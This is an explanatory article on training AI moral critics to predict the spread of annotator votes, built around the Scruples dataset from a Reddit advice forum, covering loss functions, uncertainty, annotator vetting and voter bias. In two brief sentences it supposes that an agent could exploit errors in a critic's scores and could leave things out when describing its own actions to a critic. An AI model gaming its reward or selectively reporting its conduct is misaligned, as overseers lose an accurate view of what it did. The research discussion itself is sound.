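# Learning distributions of moral judgment instead of majority labels

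## Why moral verdicts differ and what a moral critic does

A moral critic is a model that scores how acceptable an action is, so that the score can be used to train or steer another system. To build one, developers collect verdicts on short descriptions of conduct from annotators, who may be paid workers or commenters on a forum, and train a model to predict the verdict on new descriptions. Annotators often disagree, and developers commonly keep only the verdict with the most votes, called the majority label. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of moral argument in language models, notes that machine ethics research still mostly treats moral reasoning as the prediction of discrete labels. A model can instead predict the vote distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each verdict. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) proposed this in *SCRUPLES* for moral stories from a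 Reddit advice forum.

In an invented example, a man tells a friend that he can probably pick her up from the airport. Her flight is delayed until two in the morning, so he goes to bed and she pays for a taxi. When he asks ten people whether he was in the wrong, six say yes and four say no.

The majority label for this story is "wrong". A theft that all ten people condemn gets the same label, so a model trained on majority labels can't distinguish the close call from the unanimous one. The label also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of the wider public would condemn the man, a new random panel of ten would have a majority against him only about 63% of the time; it would tie 20% of the time and clear him 17% of the time. Two teams building the same dataset could therefore give his story opposite labels even if nobody changed their mind. Vote shares also vary between panels, with a standard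 error of about 15 percentage points for ten votes, but they typically shift from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7, while a majority label can switch to the opposite verdict.

### How a critic's score reaches an agent

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. The task reward usually covers the task and nothing else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games for morally relevant actions, and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned reward in expert playthroughs were immoral by their scheme. A critic can supply the missing term. In the simplest arrangement,

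$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, w(a),$$

where $w(a)$ is the critic's score for how wrong action $a$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the designer will give up to avoid it.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) warn that when two rewards are added, one can dominate the other, or the agent can settle on a compromise that is neither decent nor competent. They tried other ways of using a classifier of good and bad behaviour, trained on a children's comic strip, to guide an agent. In one test world, a small post office, the agent earned reward for stamping forms and lost some whenever it stopped to help a customer. Agents trained on the task reward multiplied by the classifier's score almost never helped. When the classifier instead re-ranked the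 agent's possible actions at every step, the agent helped far more often and collected roughly 40% of the highest task score observed.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their games. Without a critic, their agent accumulated 3.13 points of harm to others per episode. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each action the critic flagged reduced this to 2.15. Lowering the agent's value estimate for flagged actions enough to effectively rule them out reduced it to 1.90. Neither method changed progress through the games much. When the researchers replaced the critic with the games' own moral annotations, harm under the second method fell to 0.13. Most of the remaining harm was therefore due to the quality of the critic rather than how its score was applied.

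A critic can also act before the agent starts to learn. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi, a moral judgment model trained partly on Scruples, to estimate the probability that an action is good, neutral or bad. They then trained a smaller model to suggest actions, weighting each training example by one minus the probability of "bad". Their agent behaved harmfully 25% less often than other strong methods. The "moral judge" in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives feedback by returning the obligation that the agent should have respected, rather than a number.

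### Where a split vote comes from

The ten people who judged the airport story may have split because they hold different values. Some may think even a loose promise is binding, while others think nobody owes a friend a drive at two in the morning. They may also have split because the story is ambiguous. It leaves out whether the man sent a message before he went to bed, and readers fill that gap differently. Some of the votes may also be mistakes by readers who clicked the wrong button, or who skimmed the post and thought the friend had cancelled.

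Researchers divide these categories further. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, separates instructions that leave the task unclear from items that lack the information needed for a verdict. In the airport case, the instructions would be unclear if "in the wrong" could mean either "broke a promise" or "owes an apology". *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, adds a distinction between systematic and random variation, which determines whether a model can learn anything from the variation.

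Only the mistakes are noise in that sense, because a slip of attention gives no information about how people judge the man. A reader who puts sleep ahead of a loose promise will probably vote the same way next week, and so will other readers like her. The next ten readers will run into the same gap in the story. Splits caused by different priorities or missing details therefore recur, and a model can learn to predict them.

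Majority voting is a sensible way to correct annotators' mistakes, which is the best argument for it. If every attentive reader condemns an act but one annotator in five answers at random, the recorded vote will average 9 to 1 for condemnation. The majority label removes this false disagreement, while a soft label, which uses the vote distribution itself as the training target, keeps it. So the case for soft labels depends on how much of the disagreement in real data is error.

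The available figures mostly suggest that error accounts for a minority of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than 25% of those cases were pure annotation error. In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), individual annotators' stable tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement between particular pairs accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items alone would. Neither result concerns verdicts on moral stories. Closer to the subject, Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' moral values influence what they judge offensive more strongly than their geographic or cultural background does. They also report that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks, which is too often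 to ignore.

It is difficult to tell the sources of disagreement apart after annotation. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. This person seemed to read the texts quite differently from everyone else, but sparse labelling and the choice of items to label could have produced the same figures, and the data could not separate the two explanations. Researchers cannot even attempt this check on a dataset that keeps only vote totals.

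### Scoring a prediction against the votes

To compare critics, let $p$ be the shares in which people voted and $q$ the probabilities that the critic assigned. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for those probabilities, and lower is better:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c,$$

with one term for each possible verdict $c$ and, here, natural logarithms. Take a critic that gives the airport story a 0.9 probability of "wrong" and 0.1 of "not wrong". Each of the six votes against the man costs $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11, and each of the four in his favour costs $-\log 0.1$, about 2.30. The average is 0.98. A critic that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 pays more on the six votes and much less on the four, and averages 0.67.

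If the target is the majority label, $p$ is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", so the four dissenting votes drop out of the sum and the ranking of the two critics reverses.

| Critic's output (wrong / not wrong) | Penalty against the soft label | Penalty against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training lowers whichever penalty the developer picks, so on this item the majority label pushes the critic towards complete certainty and the soft label pushes it towards 0.6. The last row shows that a critic that always answers 0.5 does almost as well on a close vote as one that gets the shares exactly right. A good score on divided items alone is therefore weak evidence that a critic has learned the shares.

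Even the exact answer costs 0.67, because the votes themselves are mixed. This floor is the entropy of the vote distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. It is zero when everyone agrees and, for two verdicts, reaches its maximum of 0.69 at an even split. Whatever a critic pays above the floor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c} = H(p,q) - H(p).$$

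The overconfident critic has a divergence of 0.31, and the one that matches the vote has a divergence of zero.

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) favour the order given here because the penalty grows without limit when a model puts almost no probability on a verdict that some people chose. They are right about that penalty, but wrong that the reversed divergence is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the leading verdict. For the airport story, the reversed divergence is 0.51 for such a model and zero for one that matches the vote. The reversed order does penalise total certainty less, since the penalty stays finite.

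### Two meanings of 0.5

According to Lourie and colleagues, a critic's output of 0.5 could mean either that it is certain that half of people pick the verdict or that there is a 50% chance that everyone does. The statistical literature calls disagreement among people aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty in the critic's prediction of what people will say is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty.

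Collecting more votes distinguishes disagreement among people from the critic's uncertainty about how they would vote. Suppose that one story divides people evenly, and that a second describes a custom absent from the critic's training data, which either everyone condemns or nobody does. The critic outputs 0.5 for both. Ten new annotators will split roughly five to five on the first story, and a thousand more will leave the share who condemn it near a half. On the second, one vote is enough to show whether everyone condemns the custom or nobody does.

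Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the separation as a sum. Let $p$ now be the true vote distribution, which the model does not know, $m$ the model's average guess at it, and $y$ one further vote. Then

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y;p).$$

The first term on the right is expected disagreement, and the second is how much the model would learn from one more vote. Both stories have a total of 0.69, but it comes entirely from the first term for the evenly divided story and entirely from the second for the unfamiliar custom.

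Lail, of Composo AI, tested the idea on 500 loaded three-sided dice with known biases, using an OpenAI model as the judge. As he revealed more rolls, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of real spread stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892. The judge's stated confidence was useless, averaging 90.9 out of 100 when the description of a die contained no information and 14.8 when it was informative enough for nearly perfect predictions. Dice are much simpler than moral stories, but these results give little reason to trust the judge's stated confidence about people.

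Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, find this confusion in the standard explanation of calibration, that events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. The "event" can be either a person choosing that verdict or the model being correct. They recommend using the predicted distribution to represent variation among people and a separate mechanism to estimate the model's errors. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) gives some support for this from content moderation. The spread of a model's answers to several narrower questions captured human disagreement that its confidence in a single answer missed.

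Confusing disagreement among people with a classifier's uncertainty can affect an agent's behaviour. In one of the post-office variants, Al Nahian and colleagues multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score for good behaviour minus its score for bad. When the two scores are equal, the agent gets no reward, whether people disagree about the action or the classifier can't assess it reliably. When Hendrycks and colleagues used their critic's raw probability instead of a yes-or-no flag, harm rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and game progress fell. They attribute this to noise from an imperfect model. That seems plausible, since the critic was trained on a benchmark with high agreement across cultures, and its middling probabilities probably reflected model uncertainty more than a forecast of divided opinion.

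The boundary also depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is random only until somebody measures the coin's physical state. If the man had mentioned that he sent his friend a message, the vote might have been 2 to 8. Adding a sentence to an ambiguous story might therefore remove a split that extra annotators cannot.

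### What people judge and what is right

Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be wrong, such as whether six in ten people condemned a man, while prescriptive ethics argues over whether he was wrong. Lourie and colleagues place their work on the descriptive side and caution that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. A critic can predict votes perfectly even when those votes reflect a prejudice.

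The vote share also differs from what philosophers call moral uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) train agents whose credence, or degree of belief, is split among several ethical theories. Someone could be certain that 60% of people condemn the man and still give only 10% credence to the view that he did wrong.

The same two words also describe two ways of collecting labels. Baan and colleagues take up a 2022 proposal that a dataset's guidelines can either invite annotators' own beliefs or prescribe one belief. Under prescriptive guidelines a split vote counts as error by definition, so the labels can leave out disagreement that still exists among the public. The annotations that Hendrycks and colleagues made for their games come close to this type, because students applied a fixed framework meant to limit subjectivity. When Ammanabrolu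 and colleagues showed 210 of the annotated situations to crowd workers, five to each, the workers agreed with the official good-or-bad label only 67% of the time. Pairs of workers agreed with each other 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.30.

The designer of an agent can therefore choose between a single-verdict critic and a distributional critic, which predicts how the votes divide. A single-verdict critic gives the man at the airport the same penalty as a thief, and gives no penalty to an act that four people in ten condemn. Training could then push an agent towards such acts whenever they increase its reward. A distributional critic would output 0.6 and 0.4 and let the designer decide how heavily to penalize an act that 40% condemn. But the graded score did worse than the flag in the text games,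 and an agent may learn to exploit errors in predicted shares as easily as errors in verdicts, so it is unclear whether predicting the split makes the reward safer.

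## The Scruples dataset and what its votes measure

Even a perfect distributional critic learns only what the votes in its training data measure. In Scruples, most of those votes come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has two parts. The Anecdotes are forum stories with the commenters' verdicts, and the Dilemmas are pairs of short actions that paid workers compared.

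### The Anecdotes

Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, and 626,714 verdicts on them. They chose a forum over published stories because published stories probably misrepresent the situations people usually face. They also avoided asking crowd workers to write stories, since these often contain accidental patterns that a model can exploit without understanding the task.

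Forum users vote by writing a short code in a comment. Scruples translates the codes into five classes.

| Code | Meaning on the forum | Class in Scruples | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | Other person wrong | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | Author wrong | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody wrong | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody wrong | 4.8% |
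| INFO | Not enough information | More information needed | 2.1% |

The shares come from the 2,500 stories that the researchers set aside for tuning models. These shares look typical of the forum. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, counted about 1.26 million verdicts on 7,500 posts, leaving out requests for information. Of those verdicts, 57% were NTA and 30% were YTA.

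In one story, the author sees a salesperson at the door with flyers and an insurance company's uniform. The author opens the door, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and closes it. A friend thinks this was rude and that the salesperson deserved a chance to introduce himself. The author replies that it saved both the author and the salesperson time. All seven commenters who voted chose NTA, which Scruples records as seven votes that the salesperson was in the wrong.

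It's doubtful that all seven meant to condemn the salesperson. They could have voted NAH to clear everybody, but *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes NTA as a verdict on the post's author alone. For a critic that scores an agent's own conduct, it is safer to group the classes by whether they blame the author. Grouped this way, 34.6% of the votes blame the author, 63.3% clear the author, and the rest are requests for more information. Several later studies of the forum group the verdicts the same way.

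Other stories divided the forum. One author kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife, and 7 people voted "author wrong" while 8 voted "other person wrong". The majority label is "other person wrong", but one changed vote would have reversed it. Another author, pestered by a stranger who wanted sex, agreed to meet him and gave him the address of a Holocaust museum. Of 62 voters, 38 blamed the stranger, 17 blamed the author, 5 blamed both and 2 wanted more information.

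### From forum threads to vote counts

Lourie and colleagues took the posts and comments from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, and used rules to remove deleted, very short or irrelevant material. They used the tag in each title to determine whether the event had happened or the poster was only considering it. They also dropped posts about the forum itself.

People can edit their posts in response to comments, so the edited text may give away the verdict. To prevent this, the researchers recovered the original wording from a bot that copies each post into the comments, and discarded posts whose copy they couldn't find. This makes the prediction task fairer, but someone who arrived after an edit may have voted on details missing from the text the model is given.

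The researchers counted only direct replies to the post, because replies to other comments are less independent and often off topic. They found the verdicts with regular expressions, search patterns that also match variant spellings. If a comment contained two codes, they kept the first unless a word such as "but" or "however" came between them.

To measure errors in filtering and verdict extraction, the researchers labelled 625 posts and 625 comments by hand. The filters achieved F1 scores of 0.99 on posts and 0.97 on comments. F1 combines precision, the share of selected items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that are selected. Verdict extraction was less accurate, with an average F1 of 0.92. Recall varied by verdict, with 0.94 for "other person wrong", 0.86 for "nobody wrong" and 0.78 for "more information needed". For "author wrong", precision and recall were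 both 0.91.

These errors barely affect the overall shares, since correcting each class for its measured precision and recall would move no share by more than two percentage points. They matter more for single stories, because the median story has eight votes and one misread comment can move a share by 12.5 points. Extraction also misses votes that nobody was wrong more often than it misses votes that blame someone.

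### The Dilemmas

A vote share measures how many people condemn an act, not how badly they think of it. A forum could unanimously condemn one author for being rude and another for being violent. Lourie and colleagues built the Dilemmas partly to capture this difference in importance. They extracted short action phrases from the titles of the Anecdotes, such as "not offering to pick up my friend", and randomly matched them into 10,000 pairs, using no action more than twice.

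Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then chose the less ethical action in each pair. The researchers collected ten votes per pair in the development and test sets to estimate how well people perform. In one pair, all five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. In another, three workers thought it was worse to make a roommate pay for eating shared food, and two thought it was worse to be hurt by a friend's abortion.

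The short phrases leave out most of the justification. "Closing the door in a salesperson's face" sounds worse when the reader doesn't know about the flyers or the author's reasons. Workers must also choose one action as less ethical, even if both seem harmless. A critic trained on these votes can learn which action people consider less ethical, but the votes give it no direct evidence that either action is wrong.

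A split vote is hard to interpret for the same reason. If five workers all think two actions are equally harmless and pick one at random, they will split three to two on 62.5% of such pairs, even though they agree. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the random matching often pairs actions from unrelated contexts, neither of which is clearly worse.

They also tested whether a few underlying moral outlooks explain the divisions. They asked 1,000 additional workers to judge the same 20 pairs, then fitted a linear model that scores each worker on a few hidden traits and predicts the worker's choices from those scores. The model explained little of the variation. Workers may have moral outlooks that a linear model can't capture, but random choices between unrelated actions would produce the same result.

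### How vetting can remove dissent

Lourie and colleagues vetted workers with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) before letting them contribute to the Dilemmas. *AI2D-RST* (2019), a collection of annotated science diagrams, explains that MACE estimates whether an annotator is answering dutifully or choosing at random. It compares annotators with one another, so it doesn't need an answer key.

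MACE assumes that each item $i$ has a single true answer $T_i$. Worker $j$ gives that answer with probability $\theta_j$, the worker's reliability, and otherwise picks from a personal habit of guessing, $\xi_j$. The probability of answer $a$ is therefore

$$P(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_i] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=T_i]$ is 1 if $a$ is the true answer and 0 otherwise. The method searches for the answers and reliabilities that best fit all the votes.

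This works well for a diagram, where an arrow either connects two parts or doesn't. With moral comparisons, a worker can think carefully and still disagree, but the formula treats her disagreement as guessing. Suppose a sincere worker departs from the inferred answer on 20% of the pairs. A random guess between two actions misses that answer half the time, so MACE will fit her votes roughly as if she had guessed on 40% of the pairs, giving her a reliability of about 0.6.

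In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this weakness on simulated data. They created 150 annotators, put a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave the two groups different true opinions on some of 500 items. Each item received five labels, some of them random. As the share of divisive items rose, MACE and four other standard methods, including majority voting, kept recovering the majority group's opinion but increasingly missed the minority's. Their own method infers a separate true answer for each group, and it recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its reliability scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

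The simulated annotators disagreed strictly by group, unlike real workers, so the result shows that MACE can misclassify dissent as carelessness but not how often this happened in the Dilemmas. Lourie and colleagues don't report how many workers they turned away. They released the qualification-round votes as extra training data, though, so a researcher could check whether those votes are more divided than the approved workers' votes.

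Some vetting is still necessary to keep out workers who click at random. Attention checks are an alternative that doesn't depend on agreement, so a careful dissenter can pass as easily as anyone else. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, kept every participant who passed at least two of three such checks, which excluded only 12 of 2,171 people.

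### Who votes on the forum

Nobody vetted the commenters behind the Anecdotes, but they selected themselves by choosing to visit the forum, open a particular story and write a verdict. Goglia and colleagues found that about half of the comments on the forum contain no verdict, so even people who join a discussion often don't vote.

*Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) provides the best evidence about the voters. It analysed 126,716 verdicts given between 2018 and 2022 by commenters who had stated their gender and age in their own posts. Women wrote 81% of the comments. The median commenter was 26, and only about a tenth were older than 38. A critic trained on votes like these would mainly predict the opinions of young women who use an English-language forum.

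That description may not fit the whole forum. About 70% of its users comment without ever posting, so Hou and colleagues could not learn their gender or age. The study also left out anyone under 18. It found no strong differences in activity between users who disclosed these details and other users who both post and comment. This is some reassurance, but it provides little evidence about people who only comment.

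Hou and colleagues also tested whether commenters favour people like themselves. After controlling for the story's topic, length and popularity and for the gender and age of both people, they found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear an author who shared their gender. The effect rose to 5.43 points when the author and the author's opponent were of different genders and disappeared when they were of the same gender. Commenters, mostly young ones, were also slightly more lenient towards authors close to their own age.

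This bias is small for any single story. If a woman posts about a quarrel with a man, a drop in the share of women among the voters from 81% to 50% would by itself lower the expected vote in her favour by less than two percentage points. By comparison, with eight votes from an evenly divided forum, chance alone gives a standard error of about 18 percentage points. But chance errors cancel out over thousands of stories, while a consistent preference remains and a model can learn it.

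Studies disagree on whether the gender of a post's author affects the verdict. Botzer and colleagues found that the forum was more likely to blame authors who described themselves as men. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, matched posts by men and women to control for other differences, such as topic, and concluded that gender doesn't bias the verdicts. Their method is better suited to the question, since men may post about different conduct. It doesn't rule out the effect that Hou and colleagues measured, which depends on who is judging. Given the forum's mix of commenters, that effect by itself would favour women by only about two points on average.

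Commenters hear only the author's side, and the author decides which details to include. Neither the salesperson nor the cheating friend's wife gets to respond. This may partly explain why nearly two thirds of the votes clear the author, although people may also ask for a verdict mainly when they expect to win. In either case, the votes measure reactions to one person's account of an event. An agent that describes its own actions to a critic could also leave things out.

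### Whether the votes are independent

Using vote shares to estimate opinion usually assumes that people judged independently. On the forum, users can read earlier comments before they vote. Lourie and colleagues note that the comments appear below the response form, so users can vote before reading them but don't have to.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of other people's opinions with 2,159 participants and 135 stories from the forum. Each participant judged two stories and stated how confident they were. Some then saw the percentage of forum users who agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the stories again. In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant changed the verdict or became less confident. Among participants who saw the percentage, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned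 they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Among judgments that had room to rise in confidence, 25.9% strengthened, compared with 8.6% in the control group. If forum users respond in the same way, early comments will pull later votes towards the leading side, and the recorded shares will understate how much people would disagree in private. The size of this effect is hard to estimate from the experiment, because it counts lower confidence as weakening even if the vote stays the same, and because participants saw a clear percentage while forum users see a list of arguments.

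Evidence from the forum itself shows less conformity. After 18 hours, each post receives an official verdict. Goglia and colleagues say it comes from the total upvotes for each code, while Betti and colleagues say it comes from the highest-scoring comment. Goglia and colleagues compared comments before and after the verdict was announced in 4,695 threads. In a sample of 800, the distribution of verdicts was stable across the last 100 comments before the announcement and changed in the next 50. Yet disagreement within the threads, measured by entropy, didn't fall. People kept discussing but gave fewer verdicts, and those verdicts didn't converge on the official one.

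These findings are compatible because Goglia and colleagues mostly compared different people, since only 1% of users returned to give another verdict after the announcement, while Chen and colleagues followed the same person from one judgment to the next. The forum study also can't detect influence from the first few comments, which may have settled the verdict shares well before the 18 hours were up. It covers only threads with at least 50 comments after the announcement, which are much busier than the typical Scruples story.

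Scruples counts only written verdicts, not upvotes. Chen and colleagues made the same choice because upvotes tend to pile up on the majority or official verdict as users follow one another. But the forum's rules tell users to upvote a verdict they agree with, so someone who finds their opinion already posted may upvote it and leave, while someone who doesn't find it has more reason to write. Counting only comments could therefore make minority opinions look more common than they are, which would offset some of the pull towards the majority. No study described here measures the net effect.

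### Stories with few votes and stories with thousands

Anecdotes have a mean of 19 votes but a median of eight, because a few very popular stories have thousands more votes than the rest. Vote shares are therefore much more reliable for some stories than for others. All seven votes on the salesperson story cleared the author, but seven independent voters would do this about 13% of the time even if a quarter of the forum blamed the author, so a critic trained to predict zero blame for that story would be fitting a small sample.

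Researchers who need accurate vote shares must discard most of the forum's posts. Chen and colleagues started with 102,998 posts and found that only 9,998 had at least 50 direct comments with a usable verdict. With 50 votes, the standard error for an evenly divided story is about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish a close vote from a lopsided one. Keeping only these posts would also change the subject matter, because popular posts are not a random sample. Botzer and colleagues found that posts typically scored higher when the forum cleared their authors than when it blamed them.

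This also affects the overall class shares, which count individual votes, so a story with 2,000 votes influences them 250 times as much as a story with eight. If higher-scoring posts attract more voters, as seems likely, the 54.4% for "other person wrong" overstates how often the forum clears an ordinary story's author. The same imbalance enters training if the loss weights each vote equally instead of each story. It also complicates evaluation, because even a critic that predicted the true shares would not match the recorded ones. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best attainable score.

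### Forum opinion as a moral authority

Better sampling would not answer the objection that a forum's opinion doesn't settle what is right. This objection became prominent in 2021, when the developers of Delphi, a moral judgment model trained partly on Scruples, put it online, where anyone could type in an act and receive a verdict. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that such a system makes normative judgments even if its training data only describe what annotators thought. A user who reads "it's wrong" receives a ruling with no indication of who voted or how many disagreed.

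Delphi's developers replied that it was a research prototype for studying how well a model can predict people's moral judgments, and that nobody should use its answers as advice. The Scruples ethics statement similarly says that nobody should deploy the data or models without careful evaluation, and that practitioners should consider the norms of their own users' communities.

That reply is reasonable for a model that researchers only study. It is weaker for a moral critic, because a developer who subtracts the critic's score from an agent's reward is using forum opinion to decide what the agent should do, even if the dataset was meant only to describe that opinion. Predicting the whole distribution answers part of the criticism by showing that people disagree, but the predictions still reflect only the people who voted on the forum.

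The wisdom of crowds is the idea that many people's combined judgment is often more accurate than one person's. Chen and colleagues point out that this works when individual judgments are independent and diverse, and that even then it doesn't establish that a shared moral judgment is correct. The forum's votes are not fully independent, and the commenters whose details are known are mostly young women. Unlike a factual question, the salesperson story has no true answer to check the votes against.

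A developer can still use the votes to identify acts that are contentious among people who read one side of a story on this forum. To use the vote shares as a penalty for an agent that serves other users, the developer would need evidence that those users divide in a similar way. The most direct evidence would be their own votes on a sample of the same stories.

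## Training a model on votes instead of the majority verdict

A developer with a story and its vote counts must still choose a loss, the penalty that training reduces. Lourie and colleagues compared four losses on Scruples. Three train a critic to output one set of probabilities, and the fourth also trains it to estimate how uncertain those probabilities are. The airport story, in which six people blamed the man who went to bed and four didn't, can illustrate each loss.

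### Three losses for a single predicted split

A classifier produces a number $z_c$ for each verdict $c$, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for verdict $c$, $N$ the total, and $c^*$ the verdict with the most votes. The three losses are cross-entropy on the majority label, on the soft label and on the raw counts:

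$$L_{\text{majority}} = -\log q_{c^*}, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\log q_c, \qquad L_{\text{counts}} = -\sum_c n_c \log q_c.$$

For the airport story, the majority and soft losses are the penalties in the earlier table. If the critic outputs 0.6 for "wrong", the majority loss is 0.51 and the soft loss is 0.67. If it outputs 0.9, the majority loss is 0.11 and the soft loss is 0.98. The counts loss is ten times the soft loss, which is 6.73 for an output of 0.6 and 9.84 for 0.9.

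The factor of ten makes no difference on a single story, but it matters when stories have different numbers of votes. The counts loss weights each story by its number of votes, so popular stories dominate. The soft loss weights every story equally, so a share estimated from eight votes counts as much as one estimated from 2,000.

A critic trained on majority labels can still be uncertain about close stories, because its training data includes many similar stories whose majorities fall on different sides. But it learns the probability that a majority condemns the author, which exaggerates how one-sided opinion is. Suppose that 60% of the public would condemn the author in each of many similar stories, that ten people vote on each, and that a coin toss settles ties. About 73% of the stories then get the label "wrong", so a critic that can't tell them apart learns to output 0.73. With three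 voters per story it would learn to output about 0.65, and with 100 voters about 0.98. Collecting more votes and then discarding the minority therefore makes the distortion worse.

### The Dirichlet-multinomial layer

Adding the same constant to every $z_c$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Outputs of 1.79 and 1.39 give 0.6 and 0.4, and so do outputs of 4.09 and 3.69. Lourie and colleagues use this constant to express confidence. They exponentiate the outputs, $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, and treat the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible splits. The first pair of outputs becomes (6, 4) and the second becomes (60, 40).

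Write $S$ for the sum of the parameters. The predicted share for each verdict and the standard deviation around it are

$$m_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad \text{sd}_c = \sqrt{\frac{m_c(1-m_c)}{S+1}}.$$

The ratio of the parameters therefore gives the predicted split, by the same formula as softmax, and their sum gives the critic's confidence in it. Both (6, 4) and (60, 40) predict that 60% will condemn the man. The standard deviation is 15 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second, so a true share of 45% would be plausible under the first prediction but unlikely under the second.

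Nobody observes the true split, only the votes, so the loss has to average over the splits that the critic considers possible. The calculation first assumes that the story's split $p$ comes from the Dirichlet distribution. Given $p$, it assumes that $N$ people vote independently, which gives the multinomial probability of the counts. Multiplying the two and integrating over $p$ gives

$$P(n\mid\alpha)=\int \frac{N!}{\prod_c n_c!}\prod_c p_c^{\,n_c}\;\cdot\;\frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c p_c^{\,\alpha_c-1}\,dp
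=\frac{N!}{\prod_c n_c!}\,\frac{\Gamma(S)}{\Gamma(N+S)}\prod_c\frac{\Gamma(n_c+\alpha_c)}{\Gamma(\alpha_c)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(k)=(k-1)!$ for whole numbers. The loss is $-\log P(n\mid\alpha)$.

For whole-number parameters, the formula reduces to multiplying fractions, and the parameters act like votes already cast. With (6, 4), the chance that the first voter says "wrong" is 6/10. If she does, the chance that the second also says "wrong" is 7/11, and if both do, the chance for the third is 8/12. Multiplying ten such fractions gives the probability of one particular order of six "wrong" and four "not wrong" votes. There are 210 such orders, so the total probability is 0.175 and the loss is 1.74. With (60, 40), the chance of a "wrong" vote starts at 60/100 and changes little with each vote, so the total probability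 is 0.239 and the loss is 1.43.

Lourie and colleagues print the formula with $\Gamma(N)$ and $\Gamma(n_c)$ where the standard version has $N!$ and $n_c!$. Read literally, their version is undefined when a verdict receives no votes, as four of the five did in the salesperson story. The difference doesn't affect training, because these terms depend only on the votes, not on the critic's output.

The more confident critic did better on the airport story because its prediction was exactly right. The table gives the loss for three critics that all predict 0.6, when ten people vote in three different ways.

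| Parameters (wrong, not wrong) | Standard deviation | Votes 6 to 4 | Votes 2 to 8 | Votes 10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.35 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 1.33 |
| (6, 4) | 0.15 | 1.74 | 3.28 | 3.43 |
| (60, 40) | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.31 | 4.83 |

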